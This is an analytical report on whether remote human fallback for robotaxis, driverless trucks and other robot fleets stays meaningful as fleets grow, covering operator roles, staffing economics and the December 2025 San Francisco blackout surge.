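# Whether remote human fallback stays meaningful as robot fleets scale

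## What is remote human fallback, and what would make it a real safety layer?

Remote human fallback, or remote fallback, is any arrangement in which a person elsewhere helps, redirects, stops or drives a robot that cannot or should not continue alone. Companies that run driverless taxis, self-driving trucks, delivery robots and humanoid robots all use some version of it. It is best documented in road vehicles, where an automated driving system (the hardware and software that drives a vehicle without a human driver) handles almost the whole trip and people in a control room handle some of the rest.

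Much of what outsiders know about these control rooms dates from early 2026. On February 3, US Senator Ed Markey sent written questions to companies that run or test driverless vehicles, and seven replied: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. None disclosed how often its vehicles request help, and several called such figures trade secrets. The letters are therefore good evidence of how the companies intend remote fallback to work, but much weaker evidence of how well it works.

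### Inside the control room

A session usually starts when the vehicle sends a message. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, gives the example of an Aurora driverless truck requesting help at an unusual road closure. Motional, a robotaxi developer, gives the example of odd traffic controls at a pickup point.

SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Use Case* (2023), an industry guideline, ties requests for remote help to situations the driving system can't handle. Waymo, the largest of the seven robotaxi and truck operators by its own trip counts, has cars that also send requests when the software could confidently proceed, and some requests are only for an agent to check whether the cabin is empty or clean. A raw count of requests therefore mixes possible hazards with routine checks, and a falling count may be weak evidence of improved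 safety.

The operator sees live video and other data from the vehicle. At Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, the screen also shows what the software has detected and the vehicle's planned next move. Motional's agents get feeds from the exterior cameras and sensors but nothing from inside the cabin. Waymo's letter gave the median one-way network delay as about 150 milliseconds for its American centers and 250 for those abroad. The wait from request to answer averages "a matter of seconds", so most of it must come from assigning the request and from a person looking at the scene and deciding.

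The operator's reply may answer a question about an object, approve a plan, or give a new path around an obstruction. Tesla's operators can also move a car a short distance forward or back, unlock its doors, reboot its systems, or change its destination.

While it waits for a remote agent, Waymo's software keeps driving and trying to resolve the problem, and in the "vast majority" of cases it does so before the agent answers. A Motional car typically comes to a safe stop before a human helps. If nobody at Aurora responds, the truck carries out a safe maneuver such as pulling off the freeway.

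### Watching, advising, driving and stopping

Remote monitoring means watching robots from a distance to notice trouble, whether or not they ask for help. Zoox told Markey that its staff monitor its robotaxis but give guidance only after a request. Waymo's agents do not watch particular cars, and Tesla's watch a queue of help requests. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) treats monitoring as part of other remote work, on the grounds that people monitor well only when they know what they are looking for. Monitoring still deserves its own name in discussions of safety, because a person who never watches will rarely catch a problem that the software has missed.

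Remote assistance means sending information or advice to a robot that keeps control of its own motion. In an example from Motional, a car stops at a blocked pickup area and sends a proposed plan to a remote agent, who either approves it or suggests something else, such as two successive lane changes. The car's software then checks the surroundings again and moves only if it finds the way clear.

In remote driving, a person outside the vehicle controls its motion in real time. According to Tesla's letter, this happens only after every other intervention has failed. An operator can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and the system then caps its speed at 10 mph. Remote driving is meant to move a car out of a bad position without waiting for a first responder or Tesla employee to reach it.

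A remote operator who uses a steering wheel is not necessarily driving the car. Shi and colleagues divide driving software into three stages: sensing the scene, planning a path, and acting on the steering, throttle and brakes. Input to the sensing or planning stage counts as assistance, while input sent straight to the acting stage counts as driving. An operator who turns a wheel only to show how they would pass a shadow that the car has mistaken for an obstacle is therefore still assisting. In a case closer to driving, a Waymo tool lets a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to creep onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles. Waymo does not class this as remote driving, and as of February 2026 it had never used the tool outside training.

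The minimal risk condition is the stable state, usually a stop, that a vehicle enters when it cannot safely continue. Aurora's truck, parked off the freeway after an unanswered request, is an example. The software can often resume the trip from there by itself (Hans and Walter, 2025, *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving*), but when it cannot, somebody has to help.

Hans and Walter think remote driving is often more helpful than remote advice. They argue that advice at best returns the software to its normal performance, while a remote driver can take a truck through miles of roadworks with no usable lane markings. Hans works for Vay, a company that develops remote driving, so the preference is not surprising. But they also acknowledge that remote driving needs a much faster and steadier connection and becomes unavailable where the network is poor.

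### Three different jobs

Remote operators prevent harm, recover stopped robots, and keep the service running, though people often speak of these as one job. Checking a cabin for litter is service work, and freeing a car that has stopped behind a delivery van is recovery, but neither necessarily makes anyone safer.

SAE J3016, the engineering standard that most of the industry follows, defines remote assistance by its purpose of helping a trip continue. This definition treats it as recovery and service, and the companies mostly agree. Waymo told Markey that it does not design its requests to help with real-time collision avoidance. A car at 30 mph covers 44 feet every second, so it would travel 132 feet before a three-second answer arrived, too late to help a child who had just stepped into the road.

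Remote operators can still prevent harm when the danger develops slowly. They can disable a vehicle with a defect, or get a stopped car out of a lane where others may hit it. Recovering a stopped car also prevents harm only if leaving it there could have led to harm, so moving one along an empty alley is just recovery.

Operators can also add danger. The letters repeatedly assure readers that the software will refuse unsafe advice, but Shi and colleagues point to a gap in this protection. If a car has stopped for an object and the operator marks the area as drivable, the software may ignore the object and enter conditions in which it can no longer reliably avoid collisions. They conclude that the operator must keep watching in such cases. A design that never lets advice override a detected object would avoid this problem, but it would leave some cars stuck behind shadows they mistake for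 objects.

### A four-step test

For remote fallback to work as a safety layer, four things have to happen:

1. **Noticing.** The software or a person recognizes that the robot needs help.
2. **Answering.** A person responds while the response can still matter.
3. **Judging.** That person examines the situation independently, and could refuse what the robot proposes.
4. **Effect.** The answer can change what the robot does.

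Each step can fail on its own. A car that confidently misreads a scene sends no request, so the error goes unnoticed if no one is monitoring the car. A request can arrive when every operator is busy. An operator may rubber-stamp a proposal, approving it without a check that could have led to refusal. The robot may be unable, or not permitted, to carry out the operator's answer.

In the step of effect, Aurora's trucks act on a suggestion only if the software can find a safe way to do so, which protects against bad advice and hacked connections. But it also means that the software can still reject a suggestion when the software itself is at fault. One sensible arrangement is to let the software refuse an instruction to go but not an instruction to stop, although the truck still needs a suitable place to stop.

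The chance that the whole chain works is the product of the chances at each step, where each figure assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded:

P(chain works) = P(noticing) × P(answering) × P(judging) × P(effect)

If each of the four steps had an illustrative success rate of 0.9, the product would be 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, so roughly one case in three would get no meaningful human help. To reach 0.9 overall, each step would need about 0.974. Strong steps also can't make up for a weak one. If judging drops to 0.5 while the rest stay at 0.9, the product falls to 0.36, and raising the other three to 0.99 brings it up to only 0.49.

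Passing this test shows that a person had a real opportunity to change the outcome, but not that the person improved it. The counterfactual check for improvement is whether risk would rise if the remote human were removed and the robot instead entered its minimal risk condition and waited for someone to drive out to it.

Suppose, again only as an illustration, that 2 out of 1,000 requests would end in injury if no remote operator answered. A chain that works 66% of the time, with correct decisions whenever it works, prevents about 1.3 of those injuries. If operators' mistakes turn one in every thousand of the other requests into an injury, those mistakes add about 1.0 injuries, and the net benefit shrinks to 0.3. If operators make such mistakes twice as often, the fleet would be safer without them. A company that wants safety credit for its operators, meaning a reduction in risk that its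 safety argument attributes to them, needs evidence of both how many injuries they prevent and how many they cause.

Tesla's crash reports show how hard that evidence is to get. *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its 'Robotaxis,' data shows* (Lambert, 2026) counted five crashes under remote driving among 36 robotaxi incident reports. In Dallas, a remote operator took over a car stopped between a concrete mixer and a parked SUV, moved it forward and touched the SUV at about 0.4 mph. In Austin, an operator hit a dumpster at about 1 mph. In two earlier Austin crashes, one operator drove up a curb into a metal fence at 8 mph and another hit a construction barricade at 9 mph (Electrek, 2026).

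Crash reports contain only crashes, so Lambert's point that every remote takeover in the data ended in a collision is weak evidence against remote driving. Tesla does not disclose how often its operators take over, so nobody outside the company can calculate how often takeovers end in collisions. The five cases do show that remote driving can cause collisions that a stationary car would probably have avoided. They also suggest that low speed keeps the damage small. It is unknown whether the successful takeovers prevented anything worse.

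Aurora's design addresses the counterfactual check. Interiano wrote that if a specialist fails to respond, for whatever reason, the safety of the truck "should not be affected". If the design meets that requirement, Aurora's remote staff add little or nothing to the truck's safety, which the company has good reason to want. Motional similarly told Markey that it does not use remote help as a failsafe. Tesla's letter is less clear. The company wrote that its software can drive safely without remote assistance, but also that remote staff "play a critical part in supporting vehicle safety". These statements are consistent if the staff handle slow dangers around a stopped car, but not if they are supposed to catch driving errors.

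### What meaningful human control adds

Philosophers have studied a related question, mostly in debates over autonomous weapons, where campaigners and governments demanded "meaningful human control" but few could say exactly what it meant. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* explains that merely requiring an operator was too loose a standard because operators often have little time and partial information, and people tend to accept what an automated system offers.

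Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) defined the phrase in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They started from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, which holds that people are responsible for an action when the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. From this they derived two necessary conditions for a machine to be under meaningful human control.

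The first condition is tracking. The system, which includes the people and the organization as well as the machine, must respond to the relevant human moral reasons and facts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain this in terms of what the system would do if circumstances were different. Their example is an image classifier that correctly told wolves from huskies, but did so by relying on snow in the background. Because it was tracking the snow rather than the animal, it would have labeled a husky in snow as a wolf.

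An operator can fail in the same way. Someone who approves every proposal will have an excellent record as long as the proposals are good. The surest way to find out whether that person is judging the proposals is to show them some bad ones.

The second condition, tracing, requires that responsibility for an outcome lead back to at least one human who was in a position to bear it. A drunk driver may be unable to steer at the moment of the crash, but is responsible for choosing to drink before driving. With robots, the responsible person may be an operator, a designer or a manager. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, adds that a company cannot satisfy tracing by arbitrarily naming someone. The person named needs suitable training, the mental and physical capacity for the role, and a system that makes it technically possible to act.

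This catches a failure that the four-step test can miss. A control room that performs well on average might pass the test even if its operators do not know which of their inputs can make the software ignore an obstacle. If one of those inputs led to a death, blaming the operator would be unfair, and the responsibility would belong to those who designed the tool and the training.

The theory is also more permissive than the engineering test in one respect, because it does not require a person on duty. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow the relevant reasons to come from designers, legislators or policy-makers, so a robot with no remote operator could still be under meaningful human control if it reliably responded to those reasons and someone could answer for it. Removing the control room would then be judged on risk and responsibility rather than ruled out automatically. Staffing a control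 room also does not by itself put a fleet under human control.

The theory is limited as a measuring tool because it sets no general threshold for how reliably a system must respond, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people will disagree about whose reasons count. They also say that a system can be under meaningful human control and still pursue bad goals. Kozlovski points out that reasons sometimes don't single out one best action. For example, a remote operator may have to choose between leaving a robotaxi where it delays a bus and sending it across a solid line to clear the lane. Two careful operators could choose differently without either being wrong, so an auditor who scores them against a single correct answer would record a sound judgment as an error.

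## What pushes companies to cut remote staff as fleets grow?

Operators can answer a robot in time only if enough of them are on duty. The starting point for deciding how many that is, before any allowance for busy moments, is average demand:

operators kept busy = robots in service × requests per robot per hour × minutes per request ÷ 60

Suppose 750 robotaxis are on the road, each sends one help request an hour, and an operator spends two minutes on each request. The fleet then keeps 750 × 1 × 2 ÷ 60 = 25 operators busy. These inputs are illustrative because companies keep their real request rates secret.

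### Why each operator can cover more robots

Better software lowers the rate of requests for remote help. In its letter to Markey, Waymo wrote that improvements had "materially reduced" its requests per mile, that it expected this to continue, and that staffing would change accordingly. The company forecasts demand by city, time of day and expected mileage.

Fewer requests don't always mean proportionally less work, though. Motional told Markey that unusual static obstacles made up about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and only about 6% by early 2026, because its cars had become better at changing lanes and getting around obstacles. If software learns the easy cases first, the remaining ones may take operators longer. If a fleet's request rate halves but its average request takes twice as long, it needs as many operators as before.

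Sharing operators also raises the fleet ratio, the number of robots per remote operator on duty. If each operator looked after a fixed group of cars, a car could wait for its own operator while another operator was idle. Waymo's agents instead return to a common pool after each request and take the next one they are trained to handle.

The gain from pooling comes from statistics. If cars ask for help independently of one another, the number needing an operator at any moment follows roughly a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its average. A company might staff two standard deviations above the average, which would leave it short of operators about 2% of the time. At the rates in the example:

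- 30 cars keep one operator busy on average and need 3 on duty, or 10 cars per operator.
- 750 cars keep 25 busy and need 35, or about 21 cars per operator.
- 3,000 cars keep 100 busy and need 120, or 25 cars per operator.

Pooling alone cannot take this fleet past 30 cars per operator, because one person can handle only 30 two-minute requests in an hour. If the request rate halved, the 750-car fleet would need 20 operators, or one for about every 38 cars. So once a fleet is large, further increases in cars per operator have to come mostly from better software or faster handling. Waymo measures its agents on handling time as well as correctness, and Motional measures how long its agents take to connect and resolve a request.

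All of this assumes independent requests, and the assumption fails when a shared cause makes many cars ask at once.

### Known fleet ratios

Waymo has published the best figures. *Advice, not control* (2026), released on February 17, 2026, reported about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any given time, a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, and more than 4 million miles and 400,000 rides a week. That is about 43 vehicles per agent on duty. In a letter to Markey the same day, Waymo listed operator-to-vehicle ratios among the things it could not disclose.

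The ratio of 43 cars per agent counts every car Waymo owns, including those that are parked or charging. Waymo's cars drive four million miles a week, or about 23,800 miles an hour. At an assumed average speed of 15 mph, roughly 1,600 cars are moving at a typical moment, or about 23 per agent. The 70 agents include Waymo's Event Response Team, which handles collisions, police and towing, so fewer than 70 are free for ordinary requests.

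Measuring agent time per mile avoids having to decide which cars to count. Seventy people on duty around the clock supply 11,760 hours a week, or at most about 11 seconds of paid time for each mile driven. A human driver averaging 15 mph takes 240 seconds to drive a mile. Waymo's agents therefore can't be secretly driving the cars, and *The AV Market Strategist*, an industry newsletter quoted by Human Progress, reaches the same conclusion. This comparison doesn't show whether 11 seconds is enough for agents to make good decisions.

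According to the same newsletter, Chinese regulators long required one remote safety operator for every three vehicles, partly for traffic safety and partly for fear of job losses among millions of taxi drivers. The ratio was therefore probably never based on safety alone. Regulators have since loosened the rule. Pony.ai, a Chinese robotaxi company, disclosed 20 vehicles per operator on its first-quarter 2025 earnings call and aimed for 30 by the end of that year.

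According to the newsletter, Waymo is far ahead of its Chinese rivals. If Pony.ai's early-2025 figure counts only cars in service, the comparable figure for Waymo would be about 23 rather than 43, and most of Waymo's lead over Pony.ai's figure would disappear.

Tesla and Zoox gave Markey no ratio. Tesla named two centers, in Austin and Palo Alto, but didn't say how many people work in them. May Mobility said only that it employs "a relatively small number" of agents in Ann Arbor.

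*Avec les manutentionnaires de robotaxis* (Guillaud, 2026) repeats a 2023 figure that Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, had 1.5 workers assisting each car. That figure counts workers, only some of whom are on duty at any time. Keeping one seat filled around the clock takes 4.2 people working 40-hour weeks, before accounting for holidays and breaks. At that rate, Waymo's 70 seats would need nearly 300 people, or one for every 10 cars.

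*Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that Waymo's fleet had grown since February to 4,000 vehicles in October 2026, and that the company planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) adds a reported target of 8,000 for the end of 2026. Dividing any of these fleet sizes by February's 70 agents would be misleading, since Waymo may well have hired more. At February's ratio, though, 20,000 cars would need about 467 agents on duty. To manage with 70, Waymo would have to cut agent time per car by 85%.

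### What the operators cost

At an assumed $30 an hour each, including overheads, Waymo's 70 agents would cost about $353,000 a week, which is 9 cents a mile or 88 cents a ride. The $30 is a round number for illustration, not a figure from any company. The table applies the same hourly cost to other ratios of cars to agents, keeping the fleet at 3,000 cars and 4 million miles a week.

| Cars per operator on duty | Operators on duty | Cost per mile | Saving from the row above |
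| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3,000 | $3.78 | |
| 3 | 1,000 | $1.26 | $2.52 |
| 10 | 300 | $0.38 | $0.88 |
| 20 | 150 | $0.19 | $0.19 |
| 43 | 70 | $0.09 | $0.10 |
| 100 | 30 | $0.04 | $0.05 |
| No operators | 0 | $0.00 | $0.04 |

Nearly all of the saving comes by the time each operator covers about 10 cars. Going from one operator per car to one per 10 saves $3.40 a mile, while dismissing the last 70 operators saves 9 cents a mile. At American wages, a rule of one operator per three cars would be expensive, at $12.60 a ride, but a rule of one per 40 would cost very little.

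These costs are per mile driven, and Waymo earns nothing on miles without a passenger. Those make up nearly half of its miles in California, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). If the share is the same across its whole fleet, the remote agents cost almost 18 cents per passenger mile.

Costs follow a similar pattern in a French government model of a much smaller service. *Automated road transport systems* (2025), a working document from DGITM, the French transport ministry's directorate for infrastructure and mobility, compares the cost of a fleet of 10 automated vehicles with that of the same service run by drivers. The comparison includes automation equipment, maintenance, set-up costs, remote operators and field agents who go out to stopped vehicles. For passenger cars, with one field agent for every 10 vehicles, the automated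 service costs 63% more than the driven one when each remote operator covers a single car. It costs 11% less at three cars per operator and 37% less at 10.

So going from one car per remote operator to three is worth 74 percentage points, and going from three to 10 is worth only 26. This calculation and the table above both divide a wage by the number of cars, so one does not independently confirm the other. The break-even point, which in this case is between two and three cars per operator, is more informative.

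Field staff matter just as much in the French model. If each field agent can look after only two cars, the automated service costs 12% more than the driven one, even with 10 cars per remote operator. A company that cuts control room staff but then has to send more people out to stuck cars could easily lose money.

DGITM also calculates how many operators the fleet needs based on how often the vehicles request help. If each of the 10 vehicles makes one request an hour and each request takes three minutes, the requests occupy only half an operator's time on average. But the model requires two, three or four operators, depending on how much interruption the service will tolerate. The minimum is two, so that one can supervise the rest of the fleet while the other helps a vehicle. Once requests fall to one per vehicle every 10 hours, the fleet needs two operators at every service level tested,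 and further software improvements don't reduce that number. A fleet of thousands can spread such a minimum over many more cars, which gives large companies an advantage.

The driver accounts for over half the cost of a standard taxi service, but robotaxis need expensive sensors and computers, control centers and more maintenance, according to the International Energy Agency's *Autonomous vehicles* (2026). Robotaxi rides still cost more than ordinary ride-hailing in both the United States and China, though the gap has narrowed. The agency gives no fleet ratio or cost per mile. BCG's *Here at last the evolution of the robotaxi* puts robotaxi operating costs in some markets above $8 per kilometer, or about $13 a mile. If remote staff cost Waymo something like 9 cents a mile, that is less than 1% of BCG's figure and can't account for much of a high fare.

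Kaplan, Nurullaeva and Helveston (2024), in *Modeling the operational and labor costs of autonomous robotaxi services*, built cost models for a traditional taxi service and a robotaxi service using observations, company and regulatory documents, and interviews with 27 experts. According to Salvador's (2026) summary of the results in *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics*, robotaxis cost less to run than taxis, but labor remained a significant expense, and the number of frontline jobs fell by 57% to 76%. That would leave 24 to 43 jobs for every 100 in the taxi service, including workers who clean, charge, repair and recover the cars. These workers seem to explain why so many jobs would remain when the bill for remote staff is only 9 cents. Waymo described its remote agents as a relatively small part of the staff supporting its fleet.

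The most important factors in that study were how far each car drives in a year and how much of its time is productive. As a rough example, if a robotaxi costs $2 a mile in total to run and half its miles are empty, each passenger mile costs $4. Reducing the empty share to 40% would save 67 cents, bringing this down to $3.33, while dismissing every remote operator would save about 18 cents.

### Why companies may cut anyway

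Remote staff cost only a few cents a mile, but this becomes a large sum across a big fleet. At $30 an hour, keeping one seat filled around the clock costs about $263,000 a year, and Waymo's 70 seats cost about $18 million. At the same ratio of seats to cars, staffing a fleet of 20,000 would cost about $123 million a year. A manager who can halve that has a good reason to try, even if passengers would never notice the difference in the fare.

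Removing its entire remote workforce would also save Waymo about as much per car as it already saves by using cheaper vehicles. On the same assumption, those staff would cost about $6,100 per car per year. The IEA reports that Waymo cut the cost of a vehicle from more than $100,000 to around $70,000 by using fewer sensors and cheaper electric models, which saves about $6,000 a year over an assumed five-year life.

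Hiring can also hold back growth. Motional's training program takes about 60 days, and Waymo's agents must pass a certification test for each type of request before they handle it live. Adding almost 400 seats by the end of 2027 would mean recruiting and training well over 1,500 people. Companies can grow without this recruiting and training by reducing the request rate.

A high ratio of vehicles to operators also helps a company's image. The AV newsletter treats the ratio as important to the investment case for robotaxis, and Markey's office argues that frequent human help undermines claims of autonomy. Both concerns give companies a reason to have few operators, whether or not that makes the fleet safer.

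Some apparent cuts to remote staff may only move their work to other people. *A Systems Perspective on AI-Driven Labor Transitions* (Kaplan, Szajnfarber and Helveston, 2026) found that automating taxis spreads some old tasks over several roles, combines others into one job, and creates new roles to support the machines. If field crews or customer-service staff take over remote agents' work, the number of vehicles per remote agent rises even though the service needs as much human labor as before.

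### Moving the work abroad

A company can also keep the same number of operators and pay them less. About half of Waymo's agents work in two cities in the Philippines, through vendors that Waymo supervises. The rest work in Arizona and Michigan and include the whole Event Response Team. If the overseas half cost $10 an hour rather than $30 (again an assumption), Waymo would save about $6 million a year, or 3 cents a mile.

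Waymo presents its centers mainly as a way to provide service at all hours and to keep operating if one site fails. Time zones may help with overnight coverage, since the American night is afternoon and evening in Manila. Lower wages could also improve staffing, because spare operators would cost less, but it is not known whether Waymo uses the savings that way.

Members of both parties in Congress have objected to the use of overseas operators. Carter (2026), a Republican representative, asked the Transportation Department to investigate, citing road safety, situational awareness and national security. The department said it would respond to Carter, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that Waymo is the only one of the seven companies with overseas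 operators. Its objections are longer network delays, possible exposure to foreign laws and weaker data protection, and agents who hold a Philippine driver's license but not an American one.

The objection about delay is weak for Waymo's kind of assistance, because working from abroad adds about a tenth of a second each way to an exchange that already takes seconds. The research the report cites on dangerous delays concerns remote driving. The objection about licenses is stronger, because an agent who suggests a path needs to know what the local signs and markings mean. Waymo says it trains overseas agents in local road rules and retrains all agents every six months. It has not published test results for each center, which would show more about what agents know than a license does.

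Congress may restrict the use of overseas remote staff for driverless trucks. On May 22, 2026, a House committee voted 62–2 to advance the BUILD America 250 Act, which includes a federal framework for autonomous commercial vehicles, the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reported. The bill would require remote backup for driverless trucks to be on US soil, according to Hoodline's *Capitol Hill Puts Robot Rigs On A U.S.-Only Leash* (2026), an article labeled as AI-assisted. Aurora's specialists all work in Texas and Pennsylvania already, Interiano told Markey, so such a rule would mostly prevent truck companies from using overseas staff later, as Waymo does.

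### Reasons to keep people on duty

A company with too few remote operators can lose rides. Zoox tracks how busy its remote staff are in real time. When they are stretched, it can call in more people, transfer sessions to another center or offer riders fewer robotaxis. Offering fewer robotaxis helps staff keep up with requests but reduces revenue, so Zoox has a commercial reason to avoid it.

Interventions also help improve the software. Motional told Markey that paths reviewed by its agents can become training data, which is meant to reduce the need for assistance across the fleet. Rare requests may be especially valuable because the software has seen few similar cases. This is a reason to keep people who can judge unusual scenes, but not necessarily to have them on duty at 3 a.m. Staff could label a recording the next morning, although that would be too late to help the car.

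A stranded car creates a more immediate cost. In the French model, a remote intervention takes three minutes at 1.25 times a driver's wage, while a field visit takes 30 minutes at 1.5 times that wage, so the visit costs 12 times as much in labor. This is a strong reason to have some remote operators but a weaker reason to have spare ones. If remote operators cost $30 an hour, a field visit costs about $18 in labor, and filling one more seat around the clock costs $720 a day. The extra operator would have to prevent 40 field visits a day to pay for the seat through savings on field labor.

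Lost fares would lower that number, and so would lawsuits and damage to the company's reputation, though the last two are harder to predict. Liability can push a company either to keep operators or to cut them, since it may be blamed for an unanswered request or for an operator's bad advice.

San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie had treated the city as a laboratory for autonomous technology. But after robotaxis blocked traffic there during a blackout in December 2025 and again on July 4, 2026, he urged members of Congress to regulate their deployment, Guillaud reports. Waymo can lose permits or customers over such events, but much of the harm falls on people stuck behind its cars. A company that counts only its own losses will therefore tend to employ fewer spare operators than the city would want.

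## What happens when many robots ask for help at once?

Pooling operators offers little protection against a request surge, in which a shared cause leads many robots to ask for help at once. A control room with plenty of staff for an ordinary day can then fall far behind within minutes. The best-documented surge happened during a power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025.

### San Francisco, hour by hour

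A fire at an electrical substation left 130,000 homes and businesses without power, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city, Fortune reported. Traffic lights went dark over a wide area. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes wait for a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to cross.

Most of what the public knows about the day comes from two filings with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. Waymo (2026) answered the commission's questions on January 30. The city replied two weeks later, in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), on behalf of its fire, police and emergency management departments as well. Together they give this timeline:

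- Noon: Waymo detected the first dark signals. By its account, its cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours.
- 2:20 pm: Firefighters arriving at the substation found a Waymo car blocking traffic, and had to move it to make room for more units.
- 3 pm: Waymo began sending some cars back to their depots because its own facilities had lost power. At about the same time, 911 dispatchers started calling the hotline that Waymo runs for first responders.
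- 5 pm: Confirmation requests rose well above their usual volume and answers slowed down. Some cars stood at dark intersections until an agent replied.
- 5:14 pm: An ambulance set out for an address near Natoma and 7th Streets, and a disabled Waymo car stopped it on the way. City staff called the hotline at 5:28 and again at 5:55 to ask when a crew would come. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.
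- 5:32 pm: Firefighters set out for a fire near Grant Avenue, where a Waymo car blocked one of the units. A dispatcher called the hotline about the car at 5:43 and was still on hold at 5:53.
- 5:55 pm: Waymo suspended its ride service and stepped up efforts to park its cars or bring them back.
- 6 to 8 pm: The city received more reports about automated vehicles than at any other time that day.

Waymo resumed service the next day, except where the power was still out.

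The worst two hours for the city came after Waymo had stopped taking riders. The cars were still on the road and had to park or drive to a depot, in some cases through the same dark intersections.

Dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline during the blackout, between about 3 and 8 pm. The calls took two hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold, and one lasted 53 minutes. California's rule allows 30 seconds to answer. The hotline had failed before, on June 8, 2025, when dispatchers made five calls totaling 38 minutes without an effective response. Waymo dealt with that problem only after the mayor sent a text.

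According to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, Waymo apologized at a hearing on March 2, 2026, and blamed the surge in remote assistance requests for slow responses both to its cars and on its hotline. The overload that stranded the cars therefore also delayed the city's attempts to report them.

### What the 1,593 stops measure

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the blackout area. They logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of these, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, which SFCTA puts at 63 or more, people had to retrieve the car.

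The 96% figure doesn't measure how long the cars stood still, because a car counts as resolved whether it drove off after three minutes or 40. At two minutes each, 1,593 stops add up to 53 hours of stationary cars, and the true total must be higher. At the March hearing, Waymo declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

Waymo objects to reading the number as a measure of harm for two reasons. First, it says some of the stops had nothing to do with dark signals and may reflect erratic human drivers, a congested merge, or a car waiting behind another stationary vehicle. Second, the commission counts a stop only if the car "cannot proceed" without outside help, and Waymo argues that nobody can tell whether the help was necessary without an expert review of each case.

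Both objections are reasonable, but they do little to defend Waymo. Some of the stationary vehicles ahead were probably other Waymos. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith was struck by pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, so excluding every car stuck behind something else would omit part of the jam that the fleet itself created. Waymo could also answer the first objection by publishing how many such stops it has on a normal Saturday.

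The city identified 42 incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter of them involved more than one vehicle. In seven of the 42, stationary Waymo cars blocked public transit vehicles, delaying one by 41 minutes. The city also found at least four cases in which first responders had moved Waymo's cars, while Waymo knew of two. The city's count of incidents is cruder because it depends on people phoning in, and the city thinks its staff were too busy to record everything. It also admits that it cannot fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout.

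Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the incident an "operational management failure" and thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began to have problems. He seems right about the timing, but the software did contribute. Waymo told the commission that its cars waited at dark intersections for an agent's answer, although its letter to Markey describes cars that keep driving until an agent replies.

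### A queue of stationary cars

A simple model shows how a control room that is almost never late can suddenly develop long delays. It uses Waymo's February 2026 figures of 3,000 cars and 70 operators, and assumes for illustration that each car drives for an hour between requests and that each request takes an operator one minute.

On an ordinary day, these requests keep about 49 of the 70 operators busy. If the requests arrive at random, about one in 300 has to wait, usually for a few seconds.

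Suppose a blackout affects 829 of the cars, and each begins requesting help after every five minutes of driving. The other 2,171 request help as often as before. At first the fleet makes about 200 requests a minute, but the operators can answer only 70.

The queue doesn't grow forever, because a car that is waiting makes no new requests. Each car goes through a cycle of driving, waiting and getting an answer, and makes one request per cycle. The wait, W, levels off when the fleet makes requests exactly as fast as the operators can answer them:

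70 = 829 ÷ (5 + W + 1) + 2,171 ÷ (60 + W + 1)

The calculated wait levels off at about 14 minutes, with most of the increase in the first 20 minutes of the surge. By then the queue has stopped growing only because most of the cars in the blackout are stuck in it. Of those 829 cars, about 580 are waiting for an operator at any moment and only about 200 are driving. All the cars share one pool of operators, so a car with an ordinary problem in another city also waits about 14 minutes.

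Next, let the software improve so that each car needs help only once every 10 hours. Ordinary requests now keep about five operators busy, and the company cuts its staff from 70 to 12. Everyday service stays about as good as before. Roughly one request in 170 has to wait, for about nine seconds on average. Then the same blackout comes:

12 = 829 ÷ (5 + W + 1) + 2,171 ÷ (600 + W + 1)

The wait is now about 88 minutes. It would take a long time to level off, but a car that asked for help 20 minutes into the surge would already wait more than an hour.

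| | One request per hour | One request per 10 hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operators on duty | 70 | 12 |
| Operators busy on an ordinary day | 49 | 5 |
| Operators needed in the surge for almost no wait | at least 174 | at least 142 |
| Wait once the surge levels off | 14 minutes | 88 minutes |
| Affected cars needed to create a lasting queue | 139 | 43 |

The surge wait is longer because of the staff cut, not the better software. If the company had kept all 70 operators, the improvement would have cut that wait from 14 minutes to about six and a half. The company's everyday waiting times wouldn't show this effect of the staff cut. With the improvement, the ratio of operators needed in the surge to those ordinarily busy rises from about three and a half to 28.

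In this model, growth alone doesn't change the wait. If the fleet, the staff and the number of cars in the blackout all double, the wait is still 14 minutes. Spreading a fleet over more cities helps with local surges, because each city's blackout affects a smaller share of the cars. The danger comes from matching staff to ordinary demand as that demand falls.

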